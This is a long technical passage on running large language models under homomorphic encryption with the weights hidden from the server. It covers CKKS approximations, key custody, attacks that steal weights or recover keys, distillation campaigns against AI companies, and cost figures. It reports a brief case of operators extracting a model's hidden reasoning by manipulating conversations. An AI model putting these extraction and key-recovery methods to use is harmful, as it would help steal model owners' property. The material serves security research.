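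Most published systems use the first arrangement. Fan and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B, an openly available language model from Meta with eight billion weights, on a server that holds the weights in plaintext. They assume an honest-but-curious server, treat the weights as public, and aim to protect the prompt and everything computed from it. *Fast Homomorphic Linear Algebra with BLAS* (Bae, Cheon and colleagues, 2025) also treats readable weights as the normal case in private inference for language models.

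A paper that promises confidential weights may not hide them from the server. *ENSI* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) promises confidentiality for the provider's weights, but only from the user. Its server multiplies encrypted data by a plaintext weight matrix, so the scheme protects an owner who runs its own machines but not one who rents them.

Zama has considered encrypting the weights but advises against it for now, for two technical reasons: the owner and the user have different keys, which complicates the scheme, and multiplying two ciphertexts is "orders-of-magnitude slower" than multiplying a ciphertext by a readable constant. It recommends running the model on a server that the owner trusts, even if the user doesn't. This doesn't solve the problem of a server that the owner can't trust. In *Are model weights not encrypted?*, an undated thread on Zama's forum, Laser_beam asked whether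 the weights were still readable. The reply confirmed that "model weights are not encrypted for now" and that Zama was concentrating on inference.

### Inside a transformer layer

Language models are built from transformer layers. Llama 3 8B has 32 of them, and each represents every token as a list of 4,096 numbers. A layer normalises these numbers and multiplies them by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value for each token. The attention step multiplies queries by keys to score how relevant the tokens are to one another, turns the scores into shares with a function called softmax, and uses the shares to mix the values. The layer multiplies the result by another weight matrix and normalises again. The feed-forward part then widens each token's list to 14,336 numbers with two matrices (gate and up), applies an activation function, and shrinks the list again with a third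 (down).

| Step | Weights readable, prompt encrypted | Weights and prompt encrypted |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Polynomial approximation | The same |
| Query, key, value and output matrices | Plaintext-ciphertext | Ciphertext-ciphertext |
| Queries times keys | Ciphertext-ciphertext | The same |
| Softmax | Polynomial approximation | The same |
| Shares times values | Ciphertext-ciphertext | The same |
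| Gate, up and down matrices | Plaintext-ciphertext | Ciphertext-ciphertext |
| Activation function | Polynomial approximation | The same |
| Gate output times up output | Ciphertext-ciphertext | The same |

Even when only the prompt is encrypted, the server must compute some ciphertext-ciphertext products, because attention multiplies numbers that all come from the prompt. Encrypting the weights too means that multiplying by the seven weight matrices in each layer also requires ciphertext-ciphertext products. There are 224 of these matrices across the model, and they contain most of its weights.

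Encrypting the weights also removes some shortcuts. He et al. use BitNet, a type of language model whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1. Their server can subtract, skip or add each encrypted number instead of multiplying it, but it has to read the weight to know which to do. If the weights were encrypted, it would have to do a full multiplication for every weight, even the zeros.

The remaining steps cause trouble in every arrangement, because CKKS can't evaluate a square root, a division or an exponential directly. The server has to use polynomials that come close to these functions over a limited range. (Zama's software uses a different family of schemes, which can look up values in a table under encryption.)

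**Normalisation.** Llama divides each token's numbers by their root mean square. Under encryption, the server computes the mean of the squares, which needs only additions and multiplications, and then applies a polynomial that approximates 1/√x. He et al. combine this step with bootstrapping to refresh ciphertexts less often.

Llama's activation function, SiLU, divides x by 1 + e^(−x). Fan and colleagues first approximated it with polynomials whose degree averaged 64 per layer. They then added random errors to the unencrypted model to measure how much inaccuracy it could tolerate, and reduced the average degree to 23.

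**Softmax.** Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so that the shares add up to one. Fan and colleagues use a method by Cho and colleagues in which the server first shrinks the scores until a simple polynomial approximates the exponential well. It then recovers the shares for the original scores by repeatedly squaring the shares and dividing by their sum, since each round gives the shares for scores twice as large. For example, squaring shares of 0.75 and 0.25 gives 0.5625 and 0.0625, and dividing by their sum of 0.625 gives 0.9 and 0.1, the exact shares for doubled scores. Most layers of Llama 3 8B need two rounds, and the last needs five.

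He and colleagues replace softmax with a sigmoid, a function that treats each score separately, and report that this needs no retraining.

A polynomial is reliable only within the range it was designed for, and a wider range requires a higher degree. Fan and colleagues ran the model on sample texts, recorded the smallest and largest values at each step, and widened the ranges by a factor of 1.2. A few unusually large values can widen a range so much that every value in it needs a high-degree polynomial, so the researchers also rotated the weight matrices, a known technique for spreading these values out. A server with encrypted weights couldn't make these measurements, so the owner would have to make them beforehand and send the server the finished polynomials. These would probably reveal a little about the model's internal values.

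All this uses up levels quickly. In Fan and colleagues' final configuration, the polynomials for these functions have a combined depth of 1,290, or about 40 per layer, so the server must bootstrap within layers as well as between them.

The polynomials seem to reduce quality only slightly. When Fan and colleagues ran them without encryption, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 12.67 to 12.79. That test covered only 1,016 tokens, and their preprint still has a placeholder for the encrypted run's perplexity. They report that three encrypted runs on one 128-token input all produced the expected next token.

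### Choosing the next token

After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. An ordinary server picks the token with the highest score or draws one at random in proportion to the scores. A server that can't read the scores has to make this choice under encryption too.

Earlier methods compare scores in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. Each comparison requires a deep polynomial, because the result jumps between "greater" and "smaller", and smooth curves approximate jumps badly. The CutMax algorithm, from *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (Avitan, Baruch and colleagues, 2025), avoids comparisons. It subtracts the mean from every score, divides by a multiple of the standard deviation, adds 1 and raises the result to an odd power. Scores above the mean grow, and most of the others shrink towards zero.

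For scores of 1, 2 and 6, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation 2.16. With a multiple of 2 and a power of 5, one round gives

```
after rescaling      0.54    0.77    1.69
to the 5th power     0.04    0.27    13.97
as shares            0.003   0.019   0.978
```

The third token now has almost all of the share. Avitan and colleagues needed four rounds for models with vocabularies of about 33,000 and 152,000 tokens, and the encrypted algorithm picked the right token for all 100 prompts they tried with each model. To choose a token at random, the server first adds suitable random numbers to the encrypted scores. It can generate these numbers without encryption.

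To generate a second token, the model needs the first one as input, but the server has it only in encrypted form. When the prompt is encrypted, the user can decrypt the token, look up the list of numbers that represents it, and send that list back encrypted. Users in Fan and colleagues' system already do this lookup for the prompt, so they need a copy of the model's embedding table, which is part of the weights. Alternatively, the server can multiply the encrypted choice of token by the table and continue without the user.

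When only the weights are encrypted, the server can read the user's prompt but not the model's answer. Each generated token becomes part of the next input, so unless someone with the key decrypts it, the first layer has to multiply encrypted weights by encrypted input after the first generated token. If the embedding table is encrypted, this happens even with the prompt. The server can use a readable token to find the right row, but the row is ciphertext, and the server must multiply it by the next encrypted weight matrix.

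### What the Gentry-Lee scheme changes

Hiding the weights therefore depends on how well a server can multiply two encrypted matrices. CKKS wasn't designed for this, since it multiplies slot by slot and needs rotations to combine values in different slots. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Matrix Arithmetic* (Gentry and Lee, 2025) proposes a scheme with matrix multiplication as a basic operation, alongside addition and slot-by-slot multiplication.

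Gentry and Lee store a matrix in a polynomial with two main variables, X and Y. Evaluating the polynomial at fixed values of X and Y gives a grid of numbers, which serves as the matrix. Each entry of a matrix product comes from multiplying a row of one matrix by a column of the other, entry by entry, and adding up the results. Gentry and Lee reproduce this by giving the two polynomials a common variable Z and summing over all its fixed values. That yields the first matrix times the transpose of the second (the second matrix with its rows and columns swapped). The scheme can transpose matrices under encryption, so it can also compute the ordinary product.

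The secret key s doesn't involve Z, so it can be moved outside the sum. What remains is the toy calculation with matrices in place of numbers:

```
ΣZ (b1 + a1·s(X)) · (b2 + a2·s(Y))
    = Σ b1b2  +  s(X)·Σ a1b2  +  s(Y)·Σ b1a2  +  s(X)s(Y)·Σ a1a2
```

Each of the four sums is an ordinary matrix multiplication on the numbers inside the ciphertexts, and fast software for matrix multiplication already exists. A single key switch then returns the result to the usual two-part form. This key switch takes up to four times as much computation as a normal one. The server needs no rotations.

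The scheme can therefore multiply two encrypted matrices. Gentry and Lee (2026) name this as their first goal in slides for a talk with the same title. In their tests, it took about three times as long as multiplying an encrypted matrix by a plaintext one.

Earlier work had already weakened Zama's claim about orders of magnitude. Bae and colleagues reduce a plaintext-ciphertext matrix product to two ordinary matrix products, or to one if the server can prepare the plaintext matrix in advance. They reduce a ciphertext-ciphertext product to four. But the four-product method requires matrices at least as large as the polynomials' degree, which they put at 8,192 or more for use with FHE, so Llama 3 8B's lists of 4,096 numbers are too short. Their more general method handles any size but needs eight ordinary products. Gentry and Lee's scheme allows much smaller matrices and avoids converting the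 data between two ways of storing numbers in a polynomial.

One drawback is that its smallest unit of data is much larger than in CKKS, because each ciphertext holds a whole batch of matrices. In one test a batch contained 16 matrices of 128 by 128, so a single 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix would fill 64 batches. This may work well when the model reads a 128-token prompt, because the data also forms a matrix. But when the model writes its answer one token at a time, each token supplies only one row, and most of the matrix stays empty unless the server handles many requests together. Bae and colleagues also warn that preparatory steps that hardly matter when multiplying two large matrices can dominate the computation when one of them is a single row or column.

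The scheme also still needs polynomial approximations and bootstrapping. *Efficient Bootstrapping in Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Matrix Arithmetic* (Crockett, Gentry and colleagues, 2026) addresses bootstrapping. In tests reported in *Low-Depth Bootstrapping for Matrix-Native FHE* (Shokri and Tsoutsos, 2026), bootstrapping ranged from somewhat slower than in CKKS to nearly twice as fast.

DESILO (2026), Lee's company, presented the scheme as a way to hide prompts, inputs and outputs from the AI provider, and its announcement doesn't mention hiding weights. The algebra allows that use too, since either matrix can contain weights. However, both matrices have to be encrypted under the same secret key, so an owner and a user who each want to hide something from the server must first agree on whose key to use.

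## Who holds the decryption key, and what can leak through the answers?

When only the prompt is secret, the user makes the key, encrypts the prompt and decrypts the answer, and nobody else needs the key. That doesn't work for hidden weights. In the toy scheme, the owner's key, 321, decrypts both the user's answer, 7.07, and the weights. A user with that key could read the whole model by getting a copy of the encrypted weights, which the server has.

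### Opening the answer without opening the weights

The model owner can keep the key and decrypt every answer itself, but it must then run an always-reachable service that holds its most valuable secret. If the server needs each token in readable form before it can compute the next one, the owner has to decrypt once per token. The owner also sees everything the model tells the user. Sperling and Kulkarni (2025) object in *SONNI* that the answer is private data too, and that in some applications somebody could reconstruct the input from it.

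To keep the answer private, the owner and the user can each hold a share of the key. Suppose they split 321 into 200 for the owner and 121 for the user. Each multiplies the second part of the encrypted answer by its own share:

```
encrypted answer    b = 454,651     a = 294,536
owner computes      200 × 294,536 → 907,200     (mod 1,000,000)
user computes       121 × 294,536 → 638,856     (mod 1,000,000)
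user adds           454,651 + 907,200 + 638,856 → 707
```

Dividing by the scale of 100 gives 7.07. The owner never learns the answer, and the user never holds the whole key.

But the owner can't safely send exactly 907,200. The user also knows a, and solving for the owner's share leaves only eight candidates. The smallest is 200, and adding 121 to it gives the full key. The owner therefore adds random noise to its contribution, a step cryptographers call smudging. *HE-OFT* (2026), which describes a system for jointly fine-tuning a model under encryption, warns that CKKS with a shared key is insecure without this noise.

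In *Partially Oblivious Neural Network Inference* (Rizomiliotis, Diou and colleagues, 2022), the model owner and the user create the keys together. Both encrypt under the same public key, and the user decrypts the answer either with the secret key or through a joint computation on shares of it. Giving the user the whole secret key is safe only if the user never obtains the encrypted weights. The paper assumes an honest-but-curious server, which would not pass them on. A jointly created key also suits only one user. If the next user wants protection from the owner and other users, the owner has to encrypt all the weights again under a new key.

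Multi-key encryption avoids this repetition. The owner encrypts the weights once under its own key s, and each user encrypts inputs under a key t. The server can still multiply the two:

```
(b1 + a1·s)(b2 + a2·t) = b1b2 + a1b2·s + b1a2·t + a1a2·st
```

Decrypting the product requires both s and t. The owner and the user each produce a partial decryption with their own key, and the user combines the two, so the owner still has to help decrypt every answer.

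If the owner wants to go offline, it can give the server a switching key, which turns ciphertexts under the owner's key s into ciphertexts under the user's key t. The server switches the encrypted answer to t, and the user decrypts it without the owner's help. But the server can switch the encrypted weights in the same way, so a server and a user who collude can read the model. Proxy re-encryption has the same weakness when the proxy and the receiver collude. *HE-OFT* prevents the server from switching anything alone by having the key holders carry out each switch together, but they must then be online for each switch.

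### A small enclave as the key holder

Liu and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Practical Privacy-Preserving Solution for Outsourced Neural Network Inference*, give the key to neither the owner nor the user. A small enclave, a hardware-isolated area on the server, holds it instead:

1. The owner and the user each check a signed statement from the hardware about the code in the enclave, and share a secret key of their own with it.
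2. The enclave makes the homomorphic keys. It keeps the secret key and gives out the public one.
3. The owner encrypts the weights and the user encrypts the input. Both upload their ciphertexts to the ordinary, untrusted part of the server.
4. The untrusted part runs the network on the ciphertexts and passes the encrypted answer to the enclave.
5. The enclave decrypts the answer, encrypts it again with the user's own key and sends it to the user.

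The owner can go offline after uploading the weights. Liu and Zhang kept the enclave's work to a minimum because common Intel processors gave enclaves at most 128 megabytes of memory. The large computation runs outside the enclave, where it can use all of the server's hardware.

Liu and Zhang tested the homomorphic part on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. A five-layer network took 45.7 seconds for a batch of 16 images and nearly ten minutes for a batch of 512, or 1.1 seconds per image in the larger batch. They leave out side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as timing or memory use. An attacker who got the key out of the enclave could read the weights and every user's data.

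| Arrangement | Who takes part in each answer besides the server | Who sees the answer | Weights stay hidden only if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner decrypts | Owner | Owner and user | The owner's online key stays secret |
| Shares of one key | Owner and user | User | The owner's share stays secret |
| Separate keys | Owner and user | User | The owner's key stays secret |
| Server holds a switching key | User | User | Server and user do not collude |
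| Enclave decrypts and re-encrypts | Enclave and user | Enclave and user | The hardware's isolation holds |

### The Silver Platter attack

All five arrangements also assume that the server submits a genuine answer for decryption. Sperling and Kulkarni show what happens in the multi-key arrangement if it doesn't.

Suppose the server is working with one of the users. The user sends an ordinary encrypted input, but instead of running the model on it, the server takes some of the encrypted weights, converts them to the two-key form, which needs no secret, and returns them as the answer. This ciphertext looks as random as any other, so the owner applies its key and sends the partial decryption to the user, who applies their own key and reads the weights. Sperling and Kulkarni call this the Silver Platter attack because the thief gets the exact parameters with so little effort. The server and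 user can repeat it until they have the whole model, without the owner noticing.

Multi-key encryption doesn't protect the weights here. A server and a user can't decrypt them with their own keys, but the owner applies the missing key without checking what the ciphertext contains. Splitting a single key fails for the same reason.

At 32,768 weights per ciphertext, the attackers would need about 30 million decryptions to copy a model with a trillion weights.

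The attack would probably work on Liu and Zhang's system too, because their enclave decrypts whatever the untrusted part submits as its result. An owner who decrypts the answers itself could look for anything that resembles weights, but the server could disguise the weights by adding random numbers agreed with the user. Much less leaks if the owner or enclave releases only the chosen token. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, each decryption then reveals at most 17 bits, about one two-byte weight.

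### Hidden checks in the answer

SONNI, Sperling and Kulkarni's defence, reserves a few slots in each ciphertext for test calculations. The user sends the encrypted input to the owner, who adds secret test inputs and shuffles the slots. The owner also prepares a random test function of the same form as the model. The server computes the model's output in most slots and the test function's output in the others, without knowing which are which.

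When the result comes back, the owner multiplies every slot by a secret random number and sends the user a partial decryption, which lets the user read only the disguised values. The user rounds the values in the test slots and sends back a hash, or short fingerprint, of them. If the hash matches the one the owner calculated, the owner reveals the random numbers and the user divides them out. Otherwise the owner stops, and the user doesn't get the answer.

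The owner sees only a hash, which is meant to stop it from learning the user's answer by pointing at the wrong slots. This protection may be weaker than Sperling and Kulkarni suggest, because if only a limited number of rounded values are possible, the owner could hash them all and look for a match.

With d slots for data and m for tests, they prove that the chance of stealing k weights unnoticed is at most

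```
(d / (d + m))^k
```

plus the negligible chance of breaking the encryption or the hash. Their example is a small model with 32,768 parameters, on ciphertexts with 1,024 slots. Two test slots reduce the room for data by 0.2%. A thief who takes one parameter per answer then has a chance of 1.51 × 10⁻²⁸ of getting all of them unnoticed.

A thief who wants only a few weights is much more likely to succeed. By the same formula, with two test slots, a thief could take ten weights and escape notice 98% of the time. Using 512 test slots reduces this to less than 0.1% but takes up half the ciphertext. Two slots may still be enough for a large model, where losing a few weights hardly matters, because a thief would on average be caught after stealing about 500 weights, a tiny fraction of a trillion.

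The defence has other problems with large models. It doesn't support rotating the slots, which common methods for multiplying matrices under CKKS require. The owner also shuffles the model's parameters to match each shuffled input and sends both to the server. That is manageable for 32,768 numbers, but an owner with terabytes of weights could hardly do it for every request.

When a check fails, the owner knows somebody cheated but not whether it was the server or the user. Sperling and Kulkarni note that a dishonest user could get an honest server blacklisted this way. They expect the risk of losing the owner's business to deter a commercial server operator, but an anonymous volunteer would have less to lose.

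### No proof that the server ran the right model

The Silver Platter attack is possible because homomorphic encryption doesn't verify the computation. Anyone with the public key can make valid ciphertexts. In the toy layer, the server could replace the encrypted −3 with an encryption of 0, or return an earlier result, and the answer would still decrypt without an error.

SONNI's test slots give the owner some confidence that the server did its work, but no proof. The owner could also pose as a user and send encrypted questions whose correct answers it knows. The server can't tell these from real questions, so it risks getting caught whenever it cheats. If it cheats on 1% of answers at random, the owner has a 63% chance of catching it with a hundred test questions.

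Test questions would not expose a Silver Platter attack, because the server can answer everyone honestly except the user it is working with. To prevent the attack, the owner would need proof before each decryption that the ciphertext came from running the right model on a genuine input. Cryptographic proofs of computation exist, but producing one would add work to an already slow encrypted computation.

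### When a decrypted answer gives away the key

Even a genuine answer can be dangerous to share if the scheme is CKKS. The toy answer decrypted to 707, which is the exact 700 plus noise of 7. If the user tells the server the unrounded value, the server can write

```
454,651 + 294,536 × s = 707     (mod 1,000,000)
```

The only unknown is s. As with the key share, there are eight solutions, and the smallest is the owner's key, 321. The noise protected the key only while the noise was unknown, and the decrypted answer includes the noise.

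Li and Micciancio discovered that this also happens with real CKKS ciphertexts, as *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games* (Lee, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) explains. When only the prompt is secret, users who share decrypted answers endanger their own data. With hidden weights, however, the key may protect the owner's whole model, and users routinely receive decrypted answers.

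The standard countermeasure is noise flooding. Whoever decrypts an answer adds enough fresh random noise before releasing it to mask the noise that depends on the key. If the toy answer were released as 731 instead of 707, it would still round to 7, but the equation would no longer give the right key. The added noise makes the answer less precise.

Each released answer gives an attacker a little more information, so the added noise must be wider if the owner expects to release more answers under one key. In a security proof that Lee and colleagues checked by computer, the width grows with the square root of the number of answers, so four times as many answers need twice the noise. *HE-OFT* gives the equivalent rule that each doubling of the number of answers reduces precision by half a bit. An owner who plans for a billion answers instead of one loses about 15 more bits, or four to five decimal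 digits. Changing the key resets the count, but the owner then has to move all the encrypted weights to the new key.

Real systems may add less noise than the proofs require. *HE-OFT*'s implementation adds eight times the noise of a fresh ciphertext, the value used in its software library's tests, and the paper acknowledges that an attacker could exploit the gap through repeated queries to recover the key. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) reports that researchers got round the countermeasure when the settings suited one computation and the server ran a different one, which a malicious server could do deliberately.

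Choosing a scheme with exact arithmetic doesn't necessarily prevent key recovery. Cryptographers believed until recently that such schemes were immune, according to *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026), but researchers have since recovered keys from several mainstream libraries.

A malicious server may be able to recover the key without seeing a decrypted number. *Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity* (Bian, Choe and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the server submits altered ciphertexts and observes only whether the recipient accepts the result. The attack recovered the full key in every configuration tested. Noise flooding addresses a different leak, so the key holder should also avoid showing the server whether an answer passed its checks. An owner who stops after a failed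 SONNI check gives the server this kind of signal, although Bian and colleagues attacked ordinary CKKS with a single key.

### What users can learn from honest answers

Even if the key is safe and the server computes everything correctly, the answers users receive reveal something about the model. Avitan and colleagues note that preventing model extraction through these answers requires another mechanism in addition to homomorphic encryption.

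*From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI services, distinguishes exact extraction, which recovers a model's parameters, from functional imitation, which trains a cheaper model on its answers. Exact extraction began with small models. According to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), Tramèr and colleagues copied linear models, decision trees and shallow neural networks in 2016 with a moderate number of queries.

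For large language models, the best-known result is *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). It uses the fact that a model's last layer turns a fairly short internal list of numbers into a much longer list of scores, one for each token. Take an internal list of two numbers, p and q, and a vocabulary of three tokens:

```
W = | 1  0 |
    | 0  1 |      scores = (p, q, p + q)
    | 1  1 |
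```

The user doesn't see p and q as internal values, but will soon notice that the third score is always the sum of the first two and infer that the internal list has only two numbers. The user also learns which combinations of scores W can produce, though other matrices would produce the same ones.

The researchers used this method to recover the last layer of some of OpenAI's production models for less than $20, and estimated that recovering gpt-3.5-turbo's would cost less than $2,000. In a model the size of Llama 3 8B, this layer contains about 525 million weights, or 6.5% of the total. The method doesn't reveal earlier layers. *From Models to Services* still uses this result as its example of exact extraction from a production model.

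Imitation can produce a competing model without recovering the weights. Researchers disagree about how much capability it transfers. The same survey cites a finding that imitators mostly learn a model's style and rarely its knowledge or abilities, which would limit the danger to leading models.

AI companies consider distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, a serious threat. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026), MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these exchanges, and all three laboratories targeted specific abilities such as reasoning or coding.

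NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and claims that it significantly reduces the time and money needed to train a leading model. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) is more cautious and treats it as speculation that distillation explains the progress of DeepSeek in 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in 2026.

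The number of exchanges reflects the imitators' effort but doesn't measure how much they gained. The companies and government making the accusations have an interest in stopping the practice. Still, millions of exchanges aimed at particular skills may well transfer more than style. Imitators have to pay to train their own model, whereas someone who steals the weights gets the original model at once.

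### Limits on queries and on detail

An imitator can get round a limit on how many questions each customer can ask by opening more accounts. Anthropic described one network that ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed its requests with those of unrelated customers and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. The US agencies add that the companies spread their requests over several cloud providers and resellers, and switch automatically when one is blocked. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that some imitators also buy logs of conversations from legitimate users, which lets them collect answers without asking any questions themselves.

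Companies therefore look for suspicious patterns across many requests. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) explains that each question may look harmless, so the evidence builds up only over a longer stretch of traffic. Anthropic's own early estimate, in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), is that new methods have cut the amount of data imitators collect by around 90 to 99%.

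The owner can also reveal less in each answer. Many services return probabilities for at most 20 tokens, according to *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026). This limit makes exact extraction harder but doesn't rule it out, because researchers in 2024 were able to rebuild the full scores from the probabilities of a few top tokens.

Many homomorphic systems let the user decrypt the scores for the whole vocabulary and pick the next token, which reveals far more than the chosen token alone. With Avitan and colleagues' CutMax, the user learns only the chosen token. Choosing each token under encryption took 3.4 to 4.6 seconds on one Nvidia H100, a high-end AI chip, depending on vocabulary size.

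An attacker can train an imitation of a model using only the text of its answers. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares six extraction attacks on services that return only text. It also tests attackers who paraphrase the answers, or translate them into another language and back, before training on them, because this may remove hidden marks that would identify the source.

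Some companies also hide the reasoning a model writes before its final answer, because that reasoning is especially useful for training. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes operators who extracted such reasoning by manipulating their conversations with the model, without having to break any encryption.

Encrypting the prompts makes these attacks harder to detect, because neither the server nor the owner can read them. An owner who takes part in every decryption can still count each user's answers and refuse to decrypt more, but can't tell whether a thousand prompts came from a busy customer or from someone training a copy of the model.

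## How much does homomorphic inference cost today?

A language model running on eight high-end chips can now write a short answer to a single user's encrypted prompt in about a minute. In the systems researchers have timed so far, however, the server can still read the weights. Their running times are therefore only a starting point for estimating how much time and hardware inference would need if the weights were hidden.

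### Measured running times

The fastest published figures are for Bel-0, which Belfort Labs, a spin-off from KU Leuven in Belgium, released as a research preview on 30 November 2026. It runs Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the eight-billion-weight model that Fan and colleagues used. De Poorter (2026), Belfort's chief executive, wrote in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* that it produces about two tokens a second on eight Nvidia B200 chips. Faisal (2026) reports in *Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts* that it takes 4.8 seconds to produce the first token and then generates about 1.7 tokens a second.

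Fan and colleagues timed how long their system, Themis, takes to process a 128-token prompt on one Nvidia H100, without generating an answer. For comparison, they adapted an earlier method, THOR, to the same model and chip.

THOR was designed for BERT, an older and much smaller model that analyses text but doesn't write it. DESILO (2026), the company that promotes THOR, announced in July that the FHE Benchmarking Suite had adopted THOR as the reference implementation for encrypted language models. The suite defines tasks that anyone can rerun under the same conditions. Until now, every group has reported results on its own hardware with its own settings.

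In *FESC*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) combine homomorphic encryption with secure multi-party computation, in which the user and the server compute jointly on data split between them. They use a Mamba model, which replaces attention with a running summary of the text.

| System | Date | Model | Hardware | Time | Memory | Slowdown | Weights encrypted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bel-0 | Nov 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B | 8 B200s | 4.8 s to first token, then about 0.6 s per token | About 45 GB of keys per user | About 70 times | Apparently not |
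| Themis | Sept 2026 | Llama 3 8B | 1 H100 | 366.4 s per 128-token prompt | 58.9 GiB on the chip | – | No |
| THOR, adapted by Fan and colleagues | Sept 2026 | Llama 3 8B | 1 H100 | 1,651.9 s per 128-token prompt | – | – | No |
| THOR | July 2026 | BERT | 1 GPU | About 2 minutes per input | – | – | No |
| FESC | 2026 | 12-layer Mamba | 1 A100 | 77.3 minutes per 2,048-token input | 32.7 GB on the chip | – | No |

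Bel-0 uses Meta's published weights, and Belfort promises to hide only the prompt and the answer, so Belfort would have little reason to encrypt the weights.

The rows are hard to compare. Bel-0 produces its first token in about 1/76 of the time Themis takes to process its prompt, but it runs on eight newer chips. In chip-seconds, the gap is roughly tenfold, assuming Belfort timed a prompt of similar length.

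Encryption seems to do little harm to Bel-0's answers. According to Faisal, the encrypted model picked a different next token from the unencrypted one in 0.028% of 304,061 cases, or about 85. But the preview handles only one request at a time, with at most 128 tokens in the prompt and 513 in the whole exchange.

Belfort's chatbot also isn't private yet. Making one user's keys takes about an hour and produces about 45 gigabytes of data, most of which the server would need for its computations. Uploading them over a 100-megabit connection would take another hour. Belfort avoids this by giving all users the same key and storing it on its own servers. Clubic's *Ce chatbot chiffré peut répondre à vos questions* points out that this lets Belfort read the conversations.

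Evaluation keys might be less of a burden if the aim is to hide weights. In Liu and Zhang's design, a small enclave holds the secret key and all users encrypt under the same public key, so the server needs only one set of evaluation keys for all of them.

### Why the cost rises more than the waiting time

Bel-0 is 70 times slower than an ordinary model, producing about 2 words a second instead of 140, and it costs over 600 times as much to run. Takvim's *Uçtan uca şifreli ilk yapay zeka sohbet botu* and Clubic both cite the magazine WIRED for these figures.

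The slowdown measures how long one user waits. The cost also depends on how many chips are busy during that time and how many users share them. Llama 3.1 8B takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so without encryption it fits easily on one chip. Bel-0 needs eight:

```
slowdown               140 / 1.7    ≈ 82     (70 with the rounded figure of 2 a second)
chip time per token    82 × 8       ≈ 660
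```

This may be where "over 600" comes from. But it assumes that the ordinary chip also serves one user at a time, which a commercial service would never do. Once the chip has fetched a weight from memory, it can apply that weight to dozens of users' requests in almost no extra time.

Faisal's prices imply a larger gap, a factor of 2,000, although he also repeats the figure of 600. He gives 2,800 tokens per dollar for Bel-0 and 5.6 million for the same model without encryption. An ordinary chip generating 140 tokens a second for one user would need 11 hours to produce 5.6 million tokens, so the unencrypted price only makes sense if many users share the chip.

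Even 2,800 tokens per dollar looks optimistic. Generating them at 1.7 tokens a second takes 27 minutes on eight B200s, so each chip would have to rent for about 27 cents an hour. Such chips normally cost several dollars an hour. At an assumed three dollars, a dollar buys about 255 tokens, and the ratio to the ordinary price rises to around 22,000. Belfort may be counting on a future version that handles several requests together, but for the current preview, 600 is probably a low estimate.

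### Where the time goes

Fan and colleagues published the most detailed breakdown. For one layer from the middle of Llama 3 8B, Themis spent its time as follows:

| Stage | Seconds | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward part (gate, up and down matrices, activation function) | 4.32 | 39% |
| Bootstrapping | 2.30 | 21% |
| Attention (queries times keys, softmax, shares times values) | 1.40 | 13% |
| Rearranging numbers between steps | 1.27 | 11% |
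| Query, key and value matrices | 1.09 | 10% |
| Normalisation | 0.49 | 4% |
| Output matrix | 0.24 | 2% |
| Other | 0.01 | under 1% |
| **Total** | **11.12** | |

The stages that multiply by weights take about half the time. The polynomials that replace softmax and other non-polynomial functions take little time to evaluate. Fan and colleagues measured 0.23 seconds per layer for the polynomials whose accuracy they tuned. These polynomials add time mainly by using up levels that bootstrapping must then restore.

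The adapted version of THOR had a different bottleneck: encoding, the step that packs unencrypted weights into polynomials so that the server can multiply encrypted numbers by them. THOR's layout needed 425,984 of these polynomials per layer, and preparing them took 30.33 of the 41.37 seconds spent on weight multiplication in the model's first layer. Themis reuses each polynomial for several parts of the prompt, which cut the preparation time to 1.07 seconds and the total to 5.32 seconds.

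Storing the weights compactly and encoding them again for every prompt is more efficient than preparing all the polynomials once and keeping them. A polynomial with 65,536 coefficients takes up half a megabyte even at eight bytes per coefficient, so keeping them all in THOR's layout would take about 220 gigabytes per layer.

A server that can't read the weights can't store them as two-byte numbers and encode them as needed. The owner must encrypt all the weights in advance, and the server must store them at their full encrypted size. This saves the encoding time but takes an enormous amount of memory.

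### How much space encrypted weights need

The following figures are illustrative arithmetic. A CKKS ciphertext consists of two polynomials, and the modulus determines how many bits each coefficient needs. With 65,536 coefficients per polynomial, a modulus of 1,700 bits and 32,768 weights in each ciphertext:

```
one ciphertext       2 × 65,536 × 1,700 bits      ≈ 27.9 MB
one weight           27.9 MB / 32,768             = 850 bytes
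8 billion weights    8 billion × 850 bytes        = 6.8 TB      (unencrypted: 16 GB)
```

The model has grown 425-fold. It would take 85 H100s, with 80 gigabytes each, just to hold it.

Common guidelines allow a modulus of roughly 1,750 bits for polynomials of this length at the customary 128-bit security level, so 1,700 bits is close to the maximum. Belfort states that Bel-0 meets this level. The modulus in Fan and colleagues' experiments appears to be about 2,200 bits, and they give no security level in their description of the setup. A version of Themis with 128-bit security might well be slower.

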